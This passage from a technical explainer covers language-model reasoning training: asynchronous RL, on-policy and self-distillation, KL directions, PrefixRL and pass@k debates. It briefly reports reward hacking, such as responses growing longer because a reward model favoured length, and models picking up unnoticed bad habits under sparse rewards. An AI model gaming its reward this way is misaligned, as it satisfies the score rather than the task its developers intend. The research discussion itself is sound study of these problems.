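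Reducing waiting makes the data staler. An attempt may be several updates old when the model learns from it, and if generation resumes after an interruption, parts of the same trace will come from different versions of the model. The ratio ρ corrects for some of this, but clipping limits the correction.

Gholipour and colleagues describe a related problem that affects even fresh attempts. Developers usually generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the model's weights are identical. The training program then corrects for a policy change that never happened. Lambert credits MiniMax, a Chinese developer, with finding one cause in 2025 and fixing it by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision.

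Online training can also become unstable even with no delay. Lanchantin and colleagues saw DPO runs suddenly diverge, and in some mathematics runs the responses became very short. They also found that the model's choice of next token became much more predictable during online training on mathematics. This is risky for GRPO, because near-identical attempts tend to get the same reward. The researchers added a term to keep the choices varied, but couldn't keep the variety stable.

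Learned reward models bring back reward hacking. In the open-ended runs, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage, because it had found that using them for more updates could lead to reward hacking.

### One score for a long attempt

A right-or-wrong reward contains at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. If a correct attempt in the group of eight is 30,000 tokens long, every token gets the same +0.75, including those in dead ends. Over many groups, moves that help should appear more often in successes than in failures, so the average update points in a useful direction, but longer traces have more irrelevant tokens to average out.

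Success also becomes rarer. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,024 attempts. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. *h1* (2025) avoids this by chaining simple problems together and lengthening the chains as the model improves. Once the model can reliably do nine steps, a ten-step chain succeeds about half the time, and nearly every group contains both successes and failures. The paper proves that such a curriculum, with rewards for final answers only, can need exponentially fewer samples than training on full-length tasks from the start.

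### How training effort grows with depth

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how much online training a model needs as problems require longer chains of reasoning. They generated logic puzzles automatically so they could set the exact depth of the proof. A puzzle might state that Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, that any vertebrate with fur is a mammal, and that no mammal is a bird. The model must pick the one statement out of four that follows from the puzzle. The other three look just as plausible, but each depends on a fact or rule that the researchers removed or reversed. The real puzzles use made-up words, so the model can't rely on what it knows about animals.

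The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each depth, on puzzles of that depth and below, and counted the updates it took to reach 90% accuracy. The number of updates T grew as a power of the depth D:

$$T \propto D^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ depended on which logical words the puzzles used. Each row of the table adds one word to those above it. The last two columns measure total computation, which grows faster than the number of updates because deeper puzzles also have longer prompts and answers.

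| Logic | Exponent, updates | Updates when depth doubles | Exponent, computation | Computation when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If–then only | 1.05 | × 2.1 | 1.44 | × 2.7 |
| And | 1.67 | × 3.2 | 2.26 | × 4.8 |
| Not | 1.77 | × 3.4 | 2.26 | × 4.8 |
| Or | 2.11 | × 4.3 | 2.62 | × 6.1 |
| For all | 2.60 | × 6.1 | 3.12 | × 8.7 |

The power law is encouraging because it grows much more slowly than an exponential, which fitted the data worse at every level. But the number of updates needed still rises steeply with depth. In the richest logic, the model needed 98 updates at depth 8 and 414 at depth 14. If the same law held at depth 140, far beyond anything the researchers tested, training would take about 165,000 updates.

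The exponent depended heavily on the choice of training problems. With "and" puzzles, it was 2.36 when the model saw only puzzles of the full depth, 1.70 when it saw an even mix of depths, and 1.33 when the depth increased each time the model reached 70% accuracy. The exponent also varied with the algorithm, from 2.05 for plain GRPO to 1.70 for DAPO, the variant used in the main experiments.

Training let the model solve deeper puzzles, but in the richest logic, the models trained at the greatest depths did no better than chance on puzzles about three times as deep as those they had practised on. The skills also carried over to mathematics and science. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks in those subjects rose from 49.4% to 60.1% after training on the richest logic, but to no more than 52.0% after training on if–then puzzles.

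The puzzles' multiple-choice format may make the growth look slower than it would be on other tasks. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so only 10% of groups of eight attempts would contain no correct answer, however deep the puzzle. A model can't produce a working program or a long proof by guessing, so nearly every group could fail on a very deep task of that kind. The models were also small, and none trained on puzzles deeper than 14 steps in the richest logic.

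### Results that arrive after hours or days

Some results take far longer to arrive than any of these. In an Interconnects newsletter essay from around mid-2025, *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Lambert estimates that developers were then generating 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer in training. The tasks they hoped to train on next, such as scientific experiments, would need 1 million to 100 million tokens and might give feedback only after hours or days.

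He bases his case for optimism on mathematics and code. Many researchers had expected long reasoning to need rewards for individual steps, but simple rewards for final answers worked once developers scaled them up. The same might happen again if researchers develop algorithms that can handle much older attempts and much rarer rewards.

Lambert, however, is slightly pessimistic. Reinforcement learning usually needs many tries at similar problems, often in fast simulators, and a laboratory experiment can't run thousands of times in parallel. Rarer rewards also make it easier for a model to pick up bad habits along the way that nobody notices. He doubts that successful long-horizon products prove otherwise. OpenAI said that it trained Deep Research, which browses the web and writes reports, with the methods behind o1. Lambert thinks this training made the model more reliable at the separate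 parts of the job, and that prompting and longer running times account for the rest of its success.

Models have since become much better at long agent tasks. In a later lecture covering models released up to April 2026, Lambert describes a rapid shift from reasoning models to agents that use tools over long periods, but he still lists as an open question whether agents will need fundamentally different training recipes. The progress doesn't settle the argument, because improvements on shorter tasks could also have produced it.

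Delay alone may be manageable. If each update had to wait a day for its results, 1,000 updates would take almost three years. An asynchronous system could instead run many tasks at once and update the model every 15 minutes, for example, using results from attempts started the day before. Each attempt would then be about 96 updates old. Training still worked with attempts roughly that old in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, although the responses were far shorter.

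A shortage of attempts is harder to work around. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but an agent may get only one. The group's average then equals that attempt's reward, so the advantage is always zero. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls group baselines "structurally mismatched" to this setting. The trainer needs another estimate of the expected reward, such as one from the value model that GRPO was designed to avoid. DeepSeek's doubts about predicting the outcome of a long trace apply even more strongly to a task that lasts for days.

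## How can static data and online training be combined?

Developers usually combine static data and online training by fine-tuning a model on stored traces first and training it online afterwards. Other methods keep using the stored traces, or the teacher model that wrote them, during online training. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token written by the student, the model being trained. In self-distillation, the scorer is a copy of the student that is given a stored solution. Prefix reuse starts new attempts partway through an old successful one. These methods can use far less compute than reinforcement learning alone, but their success depends heavily on what the student can already do.

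### Imitation first, reinforcement learning second

A group of attempts that all fail gives GRPO no training signal, so the first stage has to produce a model that sometimes succeeds. If SFT on stored traces raises the success rate on a type of problem from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success rises from 0.8% to 34%.

The benefit of SFT may not appear until online training follows. In *Beyond Trajectory Imitation*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. SFT raised its average score on four mathematics tests only from 42.2 to 42.7, but GRPO then raised it to 49.9. They don't report GRPO without SFT, so it's unclear how much of the later gain depended on SFT.

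Too much SFT on too few examples can also hurt. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang et al., 2026) found that SFT on a small set of correct traces made a model more accurate in single attempts but much more predictable. After about 100 reinforcement learning updates, its chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts had dropped.

The first stage, training on static data, has to supply usable methods without making the model's outputs less varied. Online training can't easily add the methods later, because it scores only what the model writes. Thinking Machines Lab's October 2025 article *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a model that has never seen a company's internal documents. The model has almost no chance of writing the relevant facts, so a reward can almost never reinforce them, whereas SFT raises their probability directly.

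### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation, the descendant of DAgger, replaces the single score for a finished attempt with a score for each token.

1. The student attempts a problem.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point.
3. The reward for each token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

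In the fraction problem, suppose the student has written "5x = 6x -" and gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and the correct "14" a probability of 0.4. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. If the student writes "7", that mistake gets a reward of log(0.05/0.6), or -2.48, and the four correct lines before it are not penalized. If it writes "14", the reward is +0.86.

Thinking Machines Lab shows how a teacher model scored the tokens in a student model's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher most heavily penalized the tokens that began misleading phrases. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

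This method doesn't need known correct answers. The teacher can score unfinished attempts, so training can use short ones. The smaller student generates the tokens, which is the slow step, and the teacher then reads them all in one pass. But each reward is based only on the next token, not on whether that token leads the student towards a solution.

### Forward and reverse KL

On-policy distillation and SFT on a teacher's traces both bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. They measure the distance differently. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions depends on which of them supplies the weights. With π_T for the teacher and π_θ for the student, the two objectives are

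$$\text{Forward: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\sum_t\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}$$

$$\text{Reverse: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_t\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Here v runs over every possible next token, and each probability depends on the problem and the text so far. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the first line becomes the SFT loss if the trainer uses only the token the teacher chose, instead of summing over all tokens, and drops a term that doesn't involve the student.

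With two possible next tokens, A and B, the measures behave like this:

| Situation | Teacher (A, B) | Student (A, B) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student neglects a token the teacher often uses | 50%, 50% | 99%, 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| The student often uses a token the teacher avoids | 99%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the first row, A and B might each begin a good method, and forward KL penalises the student more than reverse KL does for giving one of them too little probability. In the second row, B might be the mistaken "7", and reverse KL penalises the student more than forward KL does for writing it.

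Forward and reverse KL are both zero when a student matches its teacher exactly, but a small student usually can't match a large teacher over a whole solution. Minimizing forward KL then pushes the student to cover all the teacher's methods, including ones it may execute badly, while minimizing reverse KL lets it settle on one.

### How much does on-policy distillation save?

Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base by SFT on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3, reaching 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. Extrapolating from the earlier results, the lab estimates that SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. By that estimate, on-policy distillation used a ninth of the computation SFT would have needed if the SFT traces already existed, and a thirtieth if the developer had to generate them.

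Those ratios cover only the last ten points. Counting the SFT stage that both routes share reduces the savings to a factor of about 3.4 with existing traces and 4.4 with new ones. The teachers also differed, since QwQ-32B wrote the OpenThoughts3 traces and Qwen3-8B scored the student's attempts.

The article also reprints the Qwen team's own results, in which both methods started from a model distilled offline:

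| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results in a tenth of the time, but it needed a teacher that had already been trained. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached its teacher's AIME score in under ten steps and with 50 to 100 times less computation. The article explains that most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for a good strategy, which distillation can then teach directly. Distillation therefore doesn't remove the computation needed to find the strategy in the first place.

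### Does it matter who writes the text?

Replacing SFT with on-policy distillation usually changes both the source of the training text and the direction of the KL divergence. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the two separately. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, using two learning rates and three random seeds for each combination.

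The best average accuracy was 72% when the students wrote the text and 73% when the teachers did. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% in every combination, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and was much more sensitive to the learning rate.

The update formulas help explain why. Forward KL changes the student's raw score for each possible token in proportion to π_T - π_θ. In the first row of the table of A and B, it pushes up the score of token B with a strength of 0.49. The corresponding push from reverse KL is only 0.045, because it includes a factor of π_θ, which is 0.01 here. Reverse KL therefore does little to raise the probability of a token that the student almost never produces.

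On-policy text did help in one respect, as students trained on their own attempts did better on harder versions of the number puzzle Countdown with either direction of KL. But this advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that fresh attempts are worth generating whenever a good teacher is available. It doesn't settle the question for large reasoning models, because the students were very small and the researchers had trained each student's teacher, a model from the same family, for the task. Piskorz and colleagues report that their main conclusions also held on tasks with longer reasoning and for Qwen models.

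### A stored solution as the teacher

Many developers have reference solutions but no stronger model to act as teacher. Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation, which uses the model itself as the teacher. *Aha-Flow Distillation* (Wang and Peng, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt.
2. A frozen copy of the same model sees the problem, the stored solution and the student's attempt so far, and gives a probability to every possible next token.
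3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the copy.

The copy is no better at mathematics than the student was at the start. But with 5x = 6x - 14 from the stored solution in its context, it will likely assign a higher probability to "14" than to "7" at the point where the student writes "7". This lets a static set of solutions provide feedback on every token of a new attempt. The method also doesn't need to check answers, because it compares probabilities.

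The table gives average accuracy in percent on the 2025 AIME and HMMT, another mathematics competition, as Wang and Peng report it.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 54.3 |
| SFT | 53.6 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | 57.8 | 56.3 |
| Self-distillation, original results | 58.3 | 57.2 |
| Self-distillation, reproduced by Wang and Peng | 60.8 | 57.5 |

SFT made both models slightly worse, while self-distillation improved them. Training attempts in self-distillation had at most 1,024 tokens, although the models could write up to 38,000 in the tests. Self-distillation's lead over GRPO is less certain because, for the larger model, the two sets of self-distillation results differ by 2.5 points, five times the original method's lead over GRPO.

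The stored solution can also mislead the copy. Another correct way to solve the fraction problem is to call the numerator 2k and the denominator 5k. Then 5k = 6k - 7, so k = 7 and the numerator is 14. A copy that has read 5x = 6x - 14 might penalise the "7" in this solution. Knowing the answer can also make the copy more confident than a solver should be. Wang and Peng cite earlier findings of reduced variety, overconfident updates and, in some settings, worse reasoning after self-distillation.

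### Mixing stored traces into online training

Mixed-policy methods include stored text in the online updates. LUFFY adds expert traces to GRPO's groups of sampled attempts. If a group has seven failed attempts and one correct expert trace, the average reward is 0.125 and the expert trace gets an advantage of +0.875. Without the expert trace, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. HPT adds an SFT loss on expert traces to the online objective.

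Shi and colleagues compared these methods with their own, SGPO, which uses stored solutions less directly. A language model extracts a short description of a solution's strategy, leaving out the calculations and the answer. The model being trained then attempts the problem both with and without this description in its prompt. GRPO trains it on the unaided attempts, and a forward KL term trains it to make the same choices without the description as with it. All the methods followed the same SFT stage. The table gives averages over four mathematics tests.

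| Online stage | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.9 | 49.9 | 25.2 |
| HPT | 28.2 | 49.6 | 26.3 |
| LUFFY | 28.5 | 48.8 | 26.5 |
| SGPO | 29.9 | 52.1 | 27.6 |

Expert traces gave better results than GRPO for the two lowest-scoring models but not for the strongest one, which may have needed them less. The strategy descriptions helped all three.

A teacher model can also edit the student's reasoning traces. In *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B rewrite Qwen3-1.7B's traces more concisely, then trained the smaller model on the rewrites. The trained student used up to 27.1% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. The rewriting kept the student's approach to each problem, but it may have removed searches and corrections that can help a model recover from a mistake.

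### Starting from part of an old success

Stored traces can also make hard problems easier to practise. Prefix reuse, which Setlur and colleagues call PrefixRL, gives the model the beginning of a successful solution and lets it write the rest. In the fraction problem, the model might be given the first four lines and have to write only the expansion and the final step.

The researchers chose 1,000 mathematics problems that a distilled Llama-3.1-8B had failed to solve in any of 512 attempts. They kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each problem, then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length to make 3,000 partly solved problems. The model trained on these and the 1,000 originals. Its updates used only the text it wrote itself, so it never had to imitate the stored part of a solution. This avoids the unstable updates that can arise from training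 on text the model would almost never write.

Setlur and colleagues prove that adding the partly solved problems doesn't change which policy is best if the stored solutions are correct and some policy the model can represent would write them. They also construct a case in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with solution length for ordinary reinforcement learning, but only polynomially for PrefixRL. With PrefixRL, the model can learn the last steps first, then practise from earlier starting points.

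The main baselines were reinforcement learning alone and SFT on the stored solutions followed by reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy as the SFT route with half the computation, even counting the search for correct solutions. Final accuracy on the original training problems was more than 45 percentage points higher for Llama and about 30 for Qwen3-4B. On the 2025 AIME, PrefixRL raised the Llama model's single-attempt score from 38.2% to 61.3% and beat the SFT route by 12 points. It also outperformed LUFFY and another method that trained on the stored text with corrective weights.

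Training only on partly solved problems also improved performance on the original problems, although very long solution prefixes took much longer to help. The model did more than memorise the prefixes. On one problem, many of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and about 90% of the model's first continuations used it. During training, the model gradually switched to Dirichlet's theorem, which fewer than 2% of its early attempts had mentioned.

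### When on-policy distillation fails

A student model's answers can get worse even as its agreement with the teacher increases. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value means that the teacher also assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. But the training loss measures agreement only on text the student generates. If that text becomes incoherent, the teacher's predictions may be too uncertain to be useful for training.

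Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with no training in long reasoning, as the student. The teacher discouraged the student from answering early. At points where the student had at first answered 74% of the time, it answered only 7% of the time after 100 updates, well below the teacher's 30%. But when the student continued reasoning from those points, it reached the right answer only 8% of the time, compared with 60% for the teacher. Meanwhile, the loss on one fixed batch of the student's attempts fell from 0.79 to 0.06.

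SFT on the teacher's solutions prevented the damage. One to four passes through those solutions left the student's MATH accuracy almost unchanged, at 45.7% to 47.1%, but increasing the number of passes raised its accuracy after on-policy distillation from 45.9% to 56.2%. SFT had apparently taught the student to continue the kind of reasoning that distillation would train it toward, which wasn't reflected in its MATH accuracy before distillation. Hong and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed and tested only mathematics.

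A stronger teacher can also improve a student less. In the same study, students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved substantially with teachers of their own size that had gone through reinforcement learning, but little with larger DeepSeek models that had higher scores. For the 7-billion-parameter student, the updates from the larger teacher tended to cancel one another out. The larger teacher's strongest corrections fell more often on technical content, such as numbers and mathematical facts, while those of the same-sized teacher fell more often on decisions about how to proceed. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that student and teacher need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must offer abilities that the student's training hasn't already covered.

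Individual token rewards can have the wrong sign. If the teacher gives a wrong token a probability of 0.001 and the student gives it 0.0001, the reward is +2.3, even though the token is unlikely under both models. In *On-Policy Delta Distillation*, Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found such rewards in a trace with the false statement that a Python program joins 2 and 3 to make 23. They had another model write the faulty trace, so the example doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Their alternative bases the reward on how much a token's probability changed from the teacher's base model to the finished teacher. They report better results in mathematics, science and programming than with the usual reward.

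It's also unclear why on-policy distillation works when it does. Thinking Machines Lab credits its efficiency to feedback on every token. But Liu and colleagues found that training on only the one or two tokens with the most extreme rewards in each attempt, about 0.05% of all tokens, usually worked at least as well as training on all of them. Copying the teacher more closely can't fully explain the student's gains either, because in some of the best runs the student's reasoning improved as its reverse KL from the teacher increased, and an 8-billion-parameter student overtook its 4-billion-parameter teacher on the 2025 AIME.

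### What each method still needs

| Method | Stored material | Teacher during training | Check on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | Worked solutions | None | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | Problems, and often traces for preparation | A model that gives token probabilities | No |
| On-policy self-distillation | Reference solutions | A copy of the student | No |
| LUFFY and HPT | Expert traces | None | Yes |
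| SGPO | Strategy descriptions from a stronger model's solutions | The student itself, with a description | Yes |
| PrefixRL | At least one correct solution per problem | None | Yes |

Ordinary on-policy distillation requires a strong model's token probabilities, not just its text, and comparing probabilities is simplest if both models use the same tokenizer. Methods that work from stored solutions require less. Setlur and colleagues found that prefixes from Qwen3-4B helped Llama about as much as Llama's own prefixes did.

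If no available model or person has solved a problem, there is no reference solution to show to a copy of the model and no successful attempt to cut into prefixes. A teacher could still score attempts at the problem, but it would be judging steps towards a solution it can't find itself.

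## What do models learn differently from the two kinds of training?

Online reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose better among continuations it was already fairly likely to produce, while imitation can teach it to produce text it would rarely have written itself. This may be why reinforcement learning often generalizes better to changed tasks and preserves more of the model's earlier skills, and why distillation can add methods the student model lacked. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also produce new solutions. Many of their comparisons change the data along with the training method, so differences attributed to the method may come from the data.

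### Changing the rules after training

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) trained a model under one rule and tested it under another. The model played a card game in which it had to make 24 from the numbers on four cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. With a 2, a 5, a 7 and a king, addition works under the old rule (2 + 5 + 7 + 10 = 24), but under the new rule the model needs something like 13 × 2 - (7 - 5).

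In the other task, the model navigated city streets by following written directions. It trained with compass directions, such as "north" and "southeast", and then had to switch to relative ones, such as "left" and "slightly right". Both tasks had a text version and a version with images. The table shows the share of card games solved and the share of correct navigation steps, all under the new rules.

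| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Guessing among the four relative directions should score much higher than 1.3%. The SFT model probably kept answering in compass directions, so it may still have been able to identify the correct turn.

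Neither kind of training showed the model more than one rule, so reinforcement learning can't have taught it to switch between rules. More likely, the model could already follow a rule given in the prompt, and SFT weakened that ability while reinforcement learning left it intact. If so, reinforcement learning appears to generalise better partly because it causes less forgetting.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Chu and colleagues first gave the model some SFT, which they found necessary to stabilise the format of its answers before starting PPO. During reinforcement learning, the model could also revise an answer after feedback from a checker, and allowing more rounds of revision improved generalisation.

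Later work attributes more of the generalisation gap between SFT and reinforcement learning to the SFT data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, tries to close the gap by filtering the training examples. It also notes that SFT on distilled data sometimes matches or beats reinforcement learning. The data also mattered in Wei and Kim's graph problem, where SFT failed when trained on shortest paths but succeeded when trained on an RLVR model's complete traces. The claim that "SFT memorises" is therefore too broad. Chu and colleagues showed only that SFT generalises badly when its examples all follow a single fixed rule.

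### Counting what a model can solve

Average accuracy doesn't show whether training added solutions or made existing ones more frequent. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice they draw n attempts, of which c turn out correct, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains a correct one:

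$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers it on B to zero. Average accuracy rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model solves only A, so average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

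*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On the 2024 AIME, a base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its RLVR version could.

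A large k also makes lucky guesses more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had answered correctly. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model to 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the RLVR model for 4 of 6. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the base models' success, though the AIME counts are tiny. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

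Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model could have written the RLVR model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text, and the base model's perplexity on those solutions was as low as on the more typical of its own solutions. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves, because the test covered only two problems and perplexity averages over all tokens. A crucial step that the base model would almost never take could barely raise it. For example, if a 1,000-token solution has one token with a probability of one in a million and the rest have a probability of 0.9, its perplexity is 1.13, against 1.11 without the rare token.

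By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. They conclude that distillation can teach a model new reasoning patterns and that current RLVR doesn't. But as in DeepSeek's own comparison, the advantage may come from the stronger teacher rather than from imitation itself.

### Would longer training help?

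One reply is that these runs stopped too early. *ProRL* (2025), which studies prolonged reinforcement learning, argues that enough training extends what a model can solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests how both sides could be right. Early updates mainly strengthen tokens that are already likely. Once the probabilities of those tokens have settled, later updates can shift towards tokens that began with a low probability but lead to success. So the range of problems the model can solve might shrink at first and grow later.

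Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs would overtake the base model. Increasing the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens the model's choices on problems it can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its reach.

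### A few decisive tokens

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had base models solve MATH-500 problems and recorded which token an RL-trained version ranked highest at each position. Across four pairs of models, the top-ranked tokens differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain. At those positions, the trained model's top token ranked about second on average in the base model. According to the paper's text, it never ranked below fifth, but the paper's table shows that it did at 0.01% to 0.12% of all positions, or 1 to 12 tokens in a 10,000-token solution.

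Akgül and colleagues then swapped in the trained model's token wherever the two models disagreed, and the accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. This was almost guaranteed, because both models always used their top choice, so replacing every differing token reproduces the trained model's solution. The control, which substituted random tokens from the base model's top 20, is more informative. It gave no improvement, so the gain depends on which tokens are substituted.

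Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that kept the randomness of normal sampling. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and built a hybrid of the base and trained models. The hybrid samples each token from the base model, except where the two models' top choices differ, and there it uses the trained model's choice. They differed at about 4% of positions. The table gives results in percent on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

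| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| Trained with GRPO | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

The base model caught up with the trained one at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the hybrid kept nearly all of the trained model's accuracy and solved more problems than the trained model when both had many attempts. Its lead over the trained model has a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, while its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's decisions may therefore be useful on problems it no longer solves alone. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that reinforcement learning created new reasoning paths.

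They also tested whether making likely solutions even more likely would be enough. Their method raises the base model's probability for each whole response to the fourth power, so a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on the AIME. However, the sampling procedure worked poorly on long responses, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. This may partly explain the lack of a consistent gain on the AIME.

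*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, swapped tokens between a base model and a version of it trained with DAPO. Inserting about 280 of the trained model's tokens into each of the base model's solutions raised the base model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8% to over 44%. Inserting about 173 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's solutions cut the trained model's accuracy from 45% to below 9%. DAPO also changed some predictions the base model had been confident about, so not every important change occurs where the base model was uncertain.

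Changing a small share of tokens can still make a solution very unlikely to come from the base model. Responses from the hybrid of Zhang and colleagues averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens. If the base model gave each of those choices a probability of 0.3, it would make all of them about once in 10¹³¹ attempts. Most swaps in a sample of successful solutions only changed the wording, so the base model wouldn't need to make them all. But at the same probability, even 20 essential choices would occur together only about once in 29 billion attempts. A new proof can consist entirely of words that were each among the base model's five most likely choices, so counting changed tokens can't show whether a solution is new.

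If reinforcement learning mainly picks better branches, an offline method might achieve the same result at lower cost. Akgül and colleagues propose one called ReasonMaxxer. It trains on a few hundred stored attempts by the base model and applies its loss only at tokens where the model was uncertain, favouring those that led to correct answers. They report that it matches or beats full reinforcement learning on mathematics at about a thousandth of the training cost. Like the offline methods in earlier sections, it uses only problems that the model sometimes solves.

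### Telling a new solution from a rare one

A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so the base model could in principle produce any solution. The important difference is how rare the solution was before training, which is hard to measure. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%. Even the problems that Setlur and colleagues' model had failed 512 times were solvable with more sampling.

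To show convincingly that a trained model has gained a new ability, a study would first need problems that the base model fails to solve in a very large number of attempts and the trained model solves within the same number. People would have to read the solutions, or a program would have to check more than a short answer. The problems should also be newer than both models' training data.

A fairer control would give the base model as many attempts as the training run used, or about 5.3 million for R1-Zero. If the base model would have found a solution once in that many attempts, reinforcement learning discovered the solution by search and then made it reliable. Yue and colleagues would call that better sampling, but it is a new ability for someone who can make only a few attempts.

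### What does a student copy from a trace?

Models can learn to reason by imitation even when the examples are wrong. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on long traces that they had damaged. The model still learned well from traces with wrong answers or altered numbers, but shuffling or deleting steps did much more harm. Similarly, Guha and colleagues found no clear benefit from filtering out wrong answers when they built OpenThoughts3.

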